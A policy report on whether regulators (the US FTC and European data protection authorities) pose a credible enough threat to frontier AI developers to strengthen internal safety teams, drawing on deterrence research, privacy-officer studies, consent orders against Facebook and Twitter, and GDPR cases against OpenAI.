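# How credible is the regulatory threat facing frontier AI developers?

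## What makes a regulatory threat credible

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. These companies employ people to find, measure and reduce serious risks from their own models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting against operators' instructions. Those employees make up the company's safety team, even if they work in different departments. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do to limit them.

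A safety team mostly advises. It can report that a model failed a test, or that nobody has run the test yet, but the executives who decide when the model ships also answer for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

One theory of regulation holds that an outside threat gives employees who raise safety concerns more influence within their company. A manager can set aside an employee's opinion that a release is unsafe, but if the employee can add that the release is illegal and that the regulator recently fined a competitor for the same thing, the company has to budget for a possible fine. On this view, the regulator doesn't need to understand the technology especially well, because it strengthens people inside the company who do. The theory owes much to privacy law, where researchers credited regulators with raising the standing of chief privacy officers, the senior employees responsible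 for how a company handles personal data. For any regulator to have done the same for AI safety teams since 2023, executives must first have had reason to fear penalties.

### The expected penalty

A regulatory threat is credible when a company's leaders expect the regulator to sanction the company if it breaks the rule, and the sanction would cost more than compliance. Economists combine these conditions in the expected penalty, which is the probability that the regulator catches and sanctions the company multiplied by the cost of the sanction. The paper *Certainty of Punishment* gives the standard model, in which firms break a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

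Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, but the law requires another month of safety testing. Releasing it early would bring in an extra $200 million of profit. (The figures in this example are invented.) The company's leaders compare that gain with the expected penalty, and ship early if the gain is larger.

| Chance of the fine | Fine of $10 million | Fine of $500 million | Fine of $2 billion |
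|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million: ship early | $25 million: ship early | $100 million: ship early |
| 25% | $2.5 million: ship early | $125 million: ship early | $500 million: wait |
| 100% | $10 million: ship early | $500 million: wait | $2 billion: wait |

The break-even probability is the gain divided by the fine. It is 10% for the $2 billion fine, 40% for the $500 million fine, and 2,000% for the $10 million fine. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the company will treat the $10 million fine as a fee for early release even if enforcement is certain. Even with a $2 billion fine, executives will still ship if they put the chance of paying it at 5%, since that is below the 10% break-even probability.

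A regulator with the power to order an AI model off the market can make the company lose part of the $200 million as well as pay a fine. Executives also usually have some reasons of their own to wait. If they already expect a rushed launch to cost $120 million in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, an expected penalty of $100 million is enough to change the decision, though it would not be enough alone. A moderate threat can therefore help a safety team a good deal when it has nearly persuaded executives to wait, but does little when the team is far from persuading them.

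The expected cost of enforcement depends on how likely executives think punishment is. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, a summary of research on pollution control, defines this cost by the "perceived risk" of punishment. A regulator that quietly prepares a strong case therefore doesn't deter executives until they learn about it.

### Evidence from other industries

In the arithmetic above, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine, but real companies may respond more to one than the other. The richest evidence comes from pollution control in the United States, where inspectors have visited large numbers of plants for decades and researchers can compare emissions before and after an inspection.

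*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed studies of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts. It found that monitoring and enforcement substantially reduced later violations, both at the company the regulator had targeted and at plants it had not targeted. Emissions also fell, which is reassuring because a company can sometimes cut its violations just by improving its paperwork.

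*The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) used records of inspections, fines and emissions at individual manufacturing plants, and found that a plant cut its air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. Plants in industries where pollution is cheap to reduce responded more strongly. If the same holds for AI, inspections will have the least effect where compliance costs the most, and delaying a leading model by a month is expensive.

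Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how one additional fine for water pollution affected other plants. In the year after the fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds on average. They attribute the spillover to the regulator's reputation. They think other plants saw that the agency was willing to punish and raised their estimate of the odds of being punished themselves. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

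These results come from a large enforcement system. In fiscal year 2011, according to the Regulatory Review summary, the EPA carried out 19,000 inspections and completed 3,241 civil and 250 criminal cases. Companies paid $168 million in fines, but the enforcement actions also required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than a hundred times as much. Managers convicted of environmental crimes received prison terms totalling 89 years, a penalty their companies could not take on for them.

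An industry of five or ten companies is too small for a regulator to conduct 19,000 inspections. Executives have to guess the odds of being fined from very few cases, so a single fine, or a single conspicuous failure to fine, might change their estimate a great deal.

Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, punishments, inspections and similar measures, covering offences from price-fixing to breaches of workplace safety rules. There were enough comparable results to calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

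The results for punishing companies were weak. Ten correlations between sanctions and company offending averaged 0.083, where zero means no relationship, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. For regulatory policy, which includes inspections and agency budgets, the results depended on the type of study. Eight results that compared groups of companies showed a significant deterrent effect. Eighteen correlations averaged slightly below zero, which would mean that more regulation went with more offending, but that average could easily be chance. Only a combination of several measures had a consistent effect, and its average for companies was just 0.114. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and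 again not in every type of study.

The disagreement with the pollution research probably arises partly because regulators send inspectors to plants they already suspect, so a snapshot will show inspections and violations together even if the inspections work. Studies that follow the same plant over time avoid some of this problem. They still do not settle the case for deterrence, because nearly half the effect sizes that Simpson and colleagues collected concerned environmental offences, the few studies in their review that tracked companies over time also found no clear deterrence, and the more rigorous designs tended to find less of it. Simpson and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive. Both literatures together suggest that enforcement can change what companies do, most dependably when a regulator inspects often and has more than one tool, and that a large maximum fine in a statute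 is weak evidence of deterrence.

The study closest to the position of AI developers is *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010). It examined when voluntary commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance among American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

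A safety framework is a commitment of this sort, and the finding about explicit threats suggests that fear alone may not be enough. A company that writes a framework to fend off a regulator may produce the document and little else. Steady monitoring of whether the company follows its framework looks more promising. However, these studies covered industrial pollution, which is very different from AI development. They measured violations and emissions and did not examine who won the argument inside the company, which is the part of the theory that matters most to a safety team.

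### Six questions for any regulator

The first condition for a credible threat is that the law covers the dangerous act. Much AI law starts to apply when a company puts a product on the market, but some of the risk arises earlier. A developer may run a powerful model internally for months, give it access to company systems, or let it act on the internet during a test. If a rule starts at release, a safety team can't cite it in an argument over any of this, and the expected penalty for a careless internal test is zero, however large the fine for a careless release.

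The regulator must also detect the violation. Outsiders can sample the waste a factory discharges into air and water, but most evidence about a frontier model sits on the developer's own computers, in test results the developer chose to collect and employees' messages about them. A regulator can obtain evidence by demanding documents, testing the model itself, requiring companies to report incidents, or hearing from an employee. If the law lets the company decide what counts as an incident, the chance of detection depends partly on the company's honesty.

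The size of a sanction means little except in relation to the size of the company, and OpenAI is a convenient example. Its revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to audited accounts described in RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. Its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion by the end of November 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The annualized figure is partly a projection, because OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly estimate of customers' usage based on recent data. Its actual revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion over a full year (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

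At $50 billion a year, the company takes in about $137 million a day. A fine of $1 million equals roughly ten minutes of revenue, and a fine of $500 million equals between three and four days. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, ties its ceiling for the largest developers to worldwide turnover, so the maximum fine grows with the company. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, sets a fixed ceiling for each violation, which shrinks relative to revenue as the company grows. The European ceiling also lags when a company grows this fast, because it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. The ceiling for a fine imposed in 2026 would be based on the $13.07 billion, about a quarter of the current annualized figure.

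Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much a penalty would hurt a developer. OpenAI lost around $38.5 billion in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and a company that can finance losses on that scale can finance most fines. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027. An investigation that unsettled investors, or an order that stopped sales of a leading model, could cost such a company far more than a fine.

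A regulatory threat is more credible when the regulator has shown that it will act. Its willingness depends partly on staff and budget and partly on politics, since an agency may hesitate to punish a company that its own government regards as a national asset. The two-thirds fall in violations that Shimshack and Ward measured followed fines that plants could see. Document requests and warning letters may lead to a penalty, and executives can learn something from them about an agency's intentions, but they take little effort to send. The best evidence of willingness is a completed case against a comparable company, for a comparable breach, that left the company worse off.

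Durability depends on whether the law will survive intact long enough to be enforced. A court can strike it down, a legislature can weaken it before it takes effect, and in the United States Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Executives plan for these possibilities. In the invented example, a $2 billion fine with a 25% chance of enforcement made the company wait. If its leaders also believe there is a 60% chance that the regulator will lose its powers before it can finish a case, the 25% shrinks to 10%, and the expected penalty falls from $500 million to $200 million, which equals the gain from shipping early. A serious campaign to repeal the law may be enough to cause this drop, even if the law is never repealed.

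A law could pass all these tests and still fail to help a safety team, because executives can leave compliance to the legal department. Lawyers who want to reduce the company's exposure may improve its testing, but they may also advise staff to write less down. Whether the law helps safety staff depends on what it gives them to cite. It might require the company to appoint a named person with access to the board, as some privacy laws do. It might impose a duty that only the safety team can carry out, such as completing an assessment before release, so that a manager who overrules the team knowingly puts the company in breach. Or it might protect employees who take concerns to the regulator. That protection also makes violations more likely to be detected, and even if nobody uses it, a manager who ignores a warning has to consider that the regulator might hear about it.

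## The Federal Trade Commission and the chief privacy officer

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies and found that they left privacy to mid-level managers, one of whom admitted that "we just try something". By 2012 many large companies had a chief privacy officer, and the profession's main association had more than 12,000 members. Congress had passed no general privacy law in the meantime. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, credit much of the change to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency that had few people working on privacy and seldom fined anyone over it.

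### How the FTC came to regulate privacy

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police competition, and in 1938 also told it to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". This mandate, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, covers most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to the consumer's decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

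Neither definition mentions privacy. The FTC took up the subject in 1995 at Congress's urging and at first encouraged companies to regulate themselves, as Solove and Hartzog (2014) recount in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. Websites began to post privacy policies, and the FTC treated broken promises in them as deception. It announced its first internet privacy settlement in 1998, with the web host GeoCities. But under this approach the agency could do little about a company that promised nothing, and most companies had no duty to promise anything.

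The FTC also had very little competition. Customers who sued companies for breaking their privacy policies kept losing, mostly because they couldn't show damages or judges didn't regard the policy as a contract. Congress gave the agency new powers over children's data and financial data, and in 2000 a trade arrangement with the European Union relied on it to punish American companies that broke their data-protection promises. The agency also threatened to ask Congress for legislation if websites didn't improve.

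### How a consent order works

An FTC case often starts with a consumer's complaint, a press report or a company's own disclosure, because the agency has too few staff to watch everyone. Investigators usually work in secret. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint, which the company may contest before an administrative judge or in federal court.

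Almost every company settles instead by signing a consent order, which binds it for years and makes later breaches punishable. The company doesn't have to admit wrongdoing, but it gives up the right to have a court review the order. The FTC normally publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before making it final.

The order forbids the conduct in the complaint. It often also requires the company to run a privacy or security program, keep records, and hire an outside professional to assess the program regularly. The assessor has to describe the safeguards, explain why they suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, and certify that they work. Of the 154 privacy orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 had parts lasting 20 years.

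The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek civil penalties from a company that violates an FTC order. The maximum was $16,000 per violation when Solove and Hartzog wrote, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $53,088 by 2025. A popular online service can wrong 19,000 people in an afternoon, and that many violations at the 2025 maximum would add up to about $1 billion.

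From 1997 to 2014, the FTC brought about ten privacy complaints a year, and most of the companies paid nothing. Its largest privacy fine in that period was the $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012 for breaking an earlier order, which equalled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. The FTC's privacy division had about 45 staff.

Expected fines were too low to explain why companies took the FTC seriously. Solove and Hartzog suggest that companies feared two decades of audits more than the fines. Privacy lawyers also treated the settlements as a body of precedent. Chris Wolf, who directed the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, read every new order as soon as it came out because he reasoned that other companies engaged in the same conduct could expect an investigation too. An order against one company therefore gave lawyers at many others a case to cite in meetings.

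Solove and Hartzog compare the FTC's orders to common law, which judges build up case by case. Michael Scott, a legal scholar and one of the FTC's critics, complained that the agency seemed to choose its data-security cases at random and gave companies no warning that they were breaking the law. Solove and Hartzog reply that the orders developed predictably, from general standards to specific ones, and from enforcing companies' promises to requiring what the industry already regarded as good practice.

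### What privacy officers told researchers

*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by Bamberger and Mulligan, was the first study of how American companies managed privacy since Smith's. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom other specialists had named as leaders in the field. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* puts the number of companies at nine. Most of the officers worked for large corporations, some in industries with their own privacy statute and some in industries without one. Bamberger and Mulligan later added Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. When Solove interviewed them about their 2015 book, they said they had done more than 100 interviews in all.

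The American officers described privacy statutes as a minimum that did not settle most of their decisions. The FTC worried them more. One called it an "extra layer" that no privacy officer would want to skirt. The officers followed its reports and investigations as well as its orders, and some had their jobs because the FTC had acted against their employers.

State data breach laws also helped the officers. By the time of the 2013 article, 45 states required companies to tell people when someone had gained access to their personal information. Lapses that outsiders would once have missed became news stories, and executives and directors began asking about them. The laws addressed the problem of detecting lapses, which an agency with 45 privacy specialists could never have solved through inspections.

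Surprisingly, the study found that unclear law made executives depend on their privacy officers. The FTC could decide that a practice was unfair even if the company had disclosed it somewhere in a policy, and consumers' expectations kept changing. Executives couldn't simply follow a list of requirements from the legal department, so they needed someone who could judge where the FTC and the public were heading. One officer recalled that the bosses wanted "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". This discretion let officers set their own agenda, and they spent about half their time with regulators, advocates and other privacy officers, learning things their bosses didn't know.

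The privacy officers' influence was visible in budgets and staffing. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within business units. The officer at another company made business managers responsible for compliance and sent in auditors after hearing bad news. Contacts at other companies also helped. One interviewee said a $500,000 request for a research project would fail if it came from the privacy office alone, because nobody else in the company understood the subject, but officers could point to what respected competitors were already doing.

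The comparison between countries seems to support the point about ambiguity. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's book, *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous, had the strongest privacy management, while companies in France and Spain concentrated on following rules. In France, regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, which left privacy officers with little to interpret. But the five countries studied differ in many other ways. For example, German privacy officers had allies in works councils, which represent employees and care about workplace surveillance.

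These interviews are good evidence of how successful privacy officers understood their own success, but much weaker evidence that the FTC caused it. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed people known as leaders in the field and did not claim that the answers applied to companies in general. The FTC's rise also coincided with breach laws, more press attention and a growing professional association, and the interviews can't separate the FTC's effect from theirs.

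One of the researchers' own examples suggests that pressure from sources other than regulators can change how a company handles privacy. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified Shi Tao, a dissident journalist, who then went to prison. After lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing, Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and money, and several years later it fought demands for customer data from the US National Security Agency. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in between.

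### The engineers' account

However powerful a privacy officer is, other people design the products. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, and 14 lawyers at private firms who advised on privacy. Several engineers at major technology companies said that privacy "was not a helpful concept", and others treated it as another word for encryption. Few could remember a lawyer or privacy specialist discussing a product with them, so engineers made the decisions as they went along and compliance became a matter of ticking boxes. Among the lawyers, one partner said privacy was "whatever the law says it is", and most thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data.

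Waldman's *Industry Unbound* extended this criticism, drawing on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to ZDNET's summary, the book argues that companies carried out the required assessments but went on collecting data much as before, and that vague laws made this easier. Bamberger and Mulligan thought vague law gave privacy officers room to ask for more than the minimum. Vague law can have either effect, probably depending on whose interpretation executives fear. An expert who can predict how the FTC will read an unclear rule is valuable if the agency may reject the company's reading, but if the agency never checks, the company will prefer whichever reading costs least.

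Fear of the regulator can also change what safety staff talk about. An interview on Solove's blog describes privacy professionals who used impact assessments to warn about lawsuits and investigations, though the assessments are supposed to identify dangers to consumers. A serious danger to the public that carries little legal risk will get little attention in such a process. AI safety staff who learned to argue only in terms of expected penalties could likewise struggle to draw attention to risks that no statute covers.

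Waldman's interviews don't refute the earlier study, as Waldman acknowledges. The earlier study drew on interviews with the most admired privacy officers, while Waldman interviewed engineers and outside lawyers, and neither sample represents the industry. Both accounts can be true of the same company if the privacy officer wins arguments in the boardroom but nobody passes the decisions on to the design team. Waldman also reports that companies which had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their products. This finding supports the theory, even though it comes from a study that is otherwise unfavorable to it, but interviews can't show how large the effect was.

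### Facebook under two orders

In November 2011, Facebook settled FTC accusations that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public or shared it. Facebook paid no fine. The final order, issued in 2012, required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a privacy program and hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years.

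The assessments did not prevent a larger failure. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. PwC, Facebook's assessor, had told the FTC in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

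In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking the order, more than 200 times Google's fine in 2012. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The same share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $1.2 billion. Facebook could afford the penalty, and its share price rose on the day the press first reported the figure, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

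The order that came with the penalty helped privacy staff more than the penalty did. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors and appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. Staff had to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and record their decisions. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers each had to certify to the FTC every quarter that the company was complying, and they could personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

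These terms give a safety team most of what it might want from a regulator: a protected officer, a compulsory review before release and a chief executive who has to sign. Two of the five commissioners still voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left Facebook's business model and incentives intact and gave executives immunity in exchange for too little. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had also failed to comply fully with the new order, which the company disputed.

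This sequence matters for AI developers because Facebook paid nothing for its first offence, and the FTC could demand $5 billion only because the company had already signed an order. The second settlement came nearly eight years after the first and followed an international scandal.

### The resignations at Twitter

Twitter was in a similar position when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. It had accepted an FTC order in 2011 after hackers gained administrative control of its systems. In May 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking that order by targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses it had asked users for to secure their accounts. A new order required privacy and security reviews before Twitter launched new products.

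Musk wanted new features within days. Around November 10, the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned. In an internal message quoted in press reports, a company lawyer warned that engineers would have to certify their own work's compliance with the FTC's requirements, and that this could put them at personal legal risk. The FTC said it was following developments "with deep concern" and that no chief executive was above the law.

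The order was only months old and backed by a recent $150 million penalty, but it did not give these three people enough influence to make staying worthwhile. The new owner had a high tolerance for legal risk. Because of the order, their departure did hurt Twitter, since an agency with the power to demand documents now knew where to look.

Employees who stayed had more success a few weeks later, when Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in a February 2024 letter that longtime security employees had worried this would expose users' private information and break the order, so they looked up material for the journalists instead of giving them direct access. Khan had an interest in showing that the order worked, but the incident is close to what the theory predicts. Employees refused an instruction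 from an owner who had already dismissed about half the workforce, and they had a legal document to justify refusing.

### The FTC and AI developers since 2023

Several frontier developers are already under FTC orders. Meta, formerly Facebook, is bound by the 2019 settlement, and Google by a 20-year privacy order from 2011. X, formerly Twitter, is also under an order, and it merged with Musk's AI company xAI in 2025. All these orders concern personal information. A Meta employee could cite the required privacy review if a chatbot was about to expose users' messages, but the order doesn't cover whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

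Section 5 itself might also cover broken safety commitments. A safety framework is a public promise, and a developer that promises to test each model for dangerous abilities and then skips the test may have deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise was material, or likely to affect what consumers did. Solove and Hartzog note that this requirement is awkward even for privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's bioweapons testing. Developers can also reduce their exposure to deception claims by promising less. The ban on unfair practices doesn't depend on promises, but it requires injury to consumers, so it fits a case about a chatbot that harms a child much better than one about a model that the company uses only internally.

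The FTC has shown that it can obtain evidence from AI developers. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for documents and answers that the agency had sent to OpenAI. The demand covered false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people, a software fault that had exposed some users' payment details, and how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model. Answers about risk assessment would give the regulator a direct view of a safety team's work. By the end of 2025, the FTC had announced no charges.

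In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how their chatbots, when acting as companions, affect children and teenagers. The questions covered how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement and how they enforce age limits. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to a case, but by the end of 2025 this one had produced neither a case nor a report.

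If the agency did bring a case against OpenAI, a first settlement would probably cost little in cash. The FTC used to get refunds for consumers by going straight to federal court, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A developer might worry more about having to delete a model, because it would lose sales as well as the money it had spent on training. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos, and the FTC made it delete the photos and the algorithms it had built with them. The agency has never tried this on a frontier model.

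The FTC's recent conduct gives executives little reason to expect enforcement. In 2024 the agency settled with Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC alleged that one of the assistant's features could produce detailed fake customer reviews from very little input, and the order barred Rytr from selling a service for generating reviews. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to reconsider past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, about a year after the Rytr order became final, the commissioners set it aside, saying that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

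Rytr is far from the frontier, and two commissioners had opposed the case from the start, including Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency when it reversed itself. Critics of the original theory also had a reasonable argument, since the FTC had punished a company for a tool that other people might misuse. Even so, companies supposedly feared consent orders most for their 20-year term, and the reversal weakens that threat because it shows that later commissioners may cancel an order.

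The FTC is still willing to bring some AI cases. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, has said that the administration doesn't want to strangle AI with regulation but that the agency will pursue people who use AI for fraud or make false claims, according to Mondaq's *FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director on Privacy Rules and AI Regulation*. He also said it would act against companies that break their privacy promises. The policy on fraud and false claims could cover a developer that lied about its safety testing, but probably not one that released a dangerous model without lying about it.

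Political control of the FTC has also tightened. When Solove and Hartzog wrote, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no party could hold more than three of the five seats. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without citing any of those grounds. An executive order that December enlisted the FTC in the administration's effort to override state AI laws. Section 5 has lasted since 1938 and will probably outlast this administration. State attorneys general, including California's, also enforce similarly broad state statutes. But executives deciding whether to release a model next month care about the current commissioners.

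The chatbot inquiry is the most useful of these actions to the companies' safety staff. The companies have to answer its questions about testing in writing, so an employee who wants more tests on how a chatbot treats teenagers can point out that reporting none would look bad. Staff who work on cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control have nothing comparable from the FTC. The demand to OpenAI may have helped them in 2023, when nobody knew what would follow it, but each year without charges makes it easier for a manager to ignore.

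## European data protection authorities and AI developers

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and gives regulators much stronger powers than the FTC has under Section 5. When the FTC sent OpenAI questions about ChatGPT in July 2023, after Italy had acted, it let the company keep selling the product.

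### Powers under the GDPR

The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It applies to foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent. AI developers can't ask everyone whose name appears on a web page, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". This requires a company to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its reasons for using it.

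These rules apply from the moment a company collects data, so an authority can intervene while a model is still in training.

Each EU country has an independent data protection authority, and Germany has several. An authority can demand information, inspect a company's offices, and order the company to change or stop its use of personal data. The maximum fine for breaking the law's main principles, or for disobeying an order, is €20 million or 4% of the previous financial year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 4% of 2025 revenue is about $520 million, close to the $500 million fine that the developer in the invented example would risk if enforcement looked unlikely. An order to stop using data can hurt a company sooner than a fine, because the company may have to withdraw a product on the day it complies.

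Under the EU's one-stop-shop arrangement, a company with an EU base answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where that base is. This lead authority investigates and shows its draft decision to its counterparts in other countries. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. Google, Meta, X and TikTok have their European bases in Ireland, and OpenAI joined them in 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is therefore the lead authority for most of the companies relevant to this report.

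### The data protection officer

The GDPR also creates a protected position inside the company. Article 37 requires a company to appoint a data protection officer if its core business involves monitoring people regularly and systematically, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. Under Article 38, the company must consult the officer in good time on every issue involving personal data and provide the resources the job needs. Nobody may tell the officer what conclusions to reach. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Under Article 39, the officer's tasks include monitoring compliance and dealing with the data protection authority. An American chief privacy officer may have as much influence, but only for as long as the employer allows it.

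The data protection officer also advises on new products. Before a company uses data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights, it must write an impact assessment and ask the officer for advice. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. An officer who objects to a launch can therefore record the objection in a document that the regulator may later read.

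The GDPR gives an AI safety researcher none of these rights. Managers can decide what the researcher tests, leave the researcher out of the launch decision, or close the project. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws protect some people who report wrongdoing, but they don't entitle anyone to take part in deciding whether to release a model.

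The data protection officer can't veto a launch, and the GDPR allows dismissal for reasons unrelated to the officer's duties, although Germany's stricter law requires serious cause. Fines for violating Articles 37 to 39 have a lower ceiling of €10 million or 2% of turnover. The officer must also avoid conflicts of interest, so can't decide how the company uses data and then assess that decision. A similar rule for AI developers could split a safety team, since the people who test a model's safeguards may have helped to design them.

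### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' data. Press reports of the fault prompted the Italian authority, known as the Garante, to investigate, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On April 11, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and ordered the company to make several changes. ChatGPT returned at the end of the month.

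The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt their data out of training, and introduced an age check. It gives the Garante and other European authorities much of the credit for OpenAI's decisions to set up in Europe and appoint a data protection officer. They probably deserve some of it, but OpenAI had created its Irish subsidiary on March 24, six days before the ban, so it was already planning for Europe.

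The Garante began proceedings to penalize OpenAI in January 2024 and adopted its decision that November. In December it announced a fine of €15 million, or $15.6 million according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). This was about a day and a half of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had explained its use of data poorly, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted the company for not reporting the March 2023 breach to it and for not running a publicity campaign it had ordered that spring. This time it ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

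OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on March 18, 2026, it annulled the decision. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law, because the judge concluded that the Garante no longer had the authority to punish it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante began its proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante sent Ireland its material on violations it considered ongoing, but kept those it thought had ended before that date. The judge rejected this distinction. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority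 has already made its final decision. The judge added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the nature of each violation before deciding who had jurisdiction. Other authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, which would mean nobody could punish the violations from ChatGPT's launch. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes instead that Ireland will deal with the alleged violations. No appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

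A developer facing fines from several countries now has a reason to open a European office before any of those countries reaches a decision. *Establish, Then Escape?* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no base in the EU, which about a dozen authorities are investigating separately. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all those cases by setting up in one EU country.

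The ruling does less to weaken national authorities' power to take urgent temporary measures, which led to the changes to ChatGPT. They can still use it when another country's authority leads, and the Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. The Garante has also continued to fine companies, though the fines have been small. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. One of the violations was completing the required impact assessment late.

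### Meta AI and Grok in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has led developers to change their plans without fining them. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 (Kroet, 2025). In March 2024 the company told the commission that it planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The commission objected, and Meta paused the plan in June, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*.

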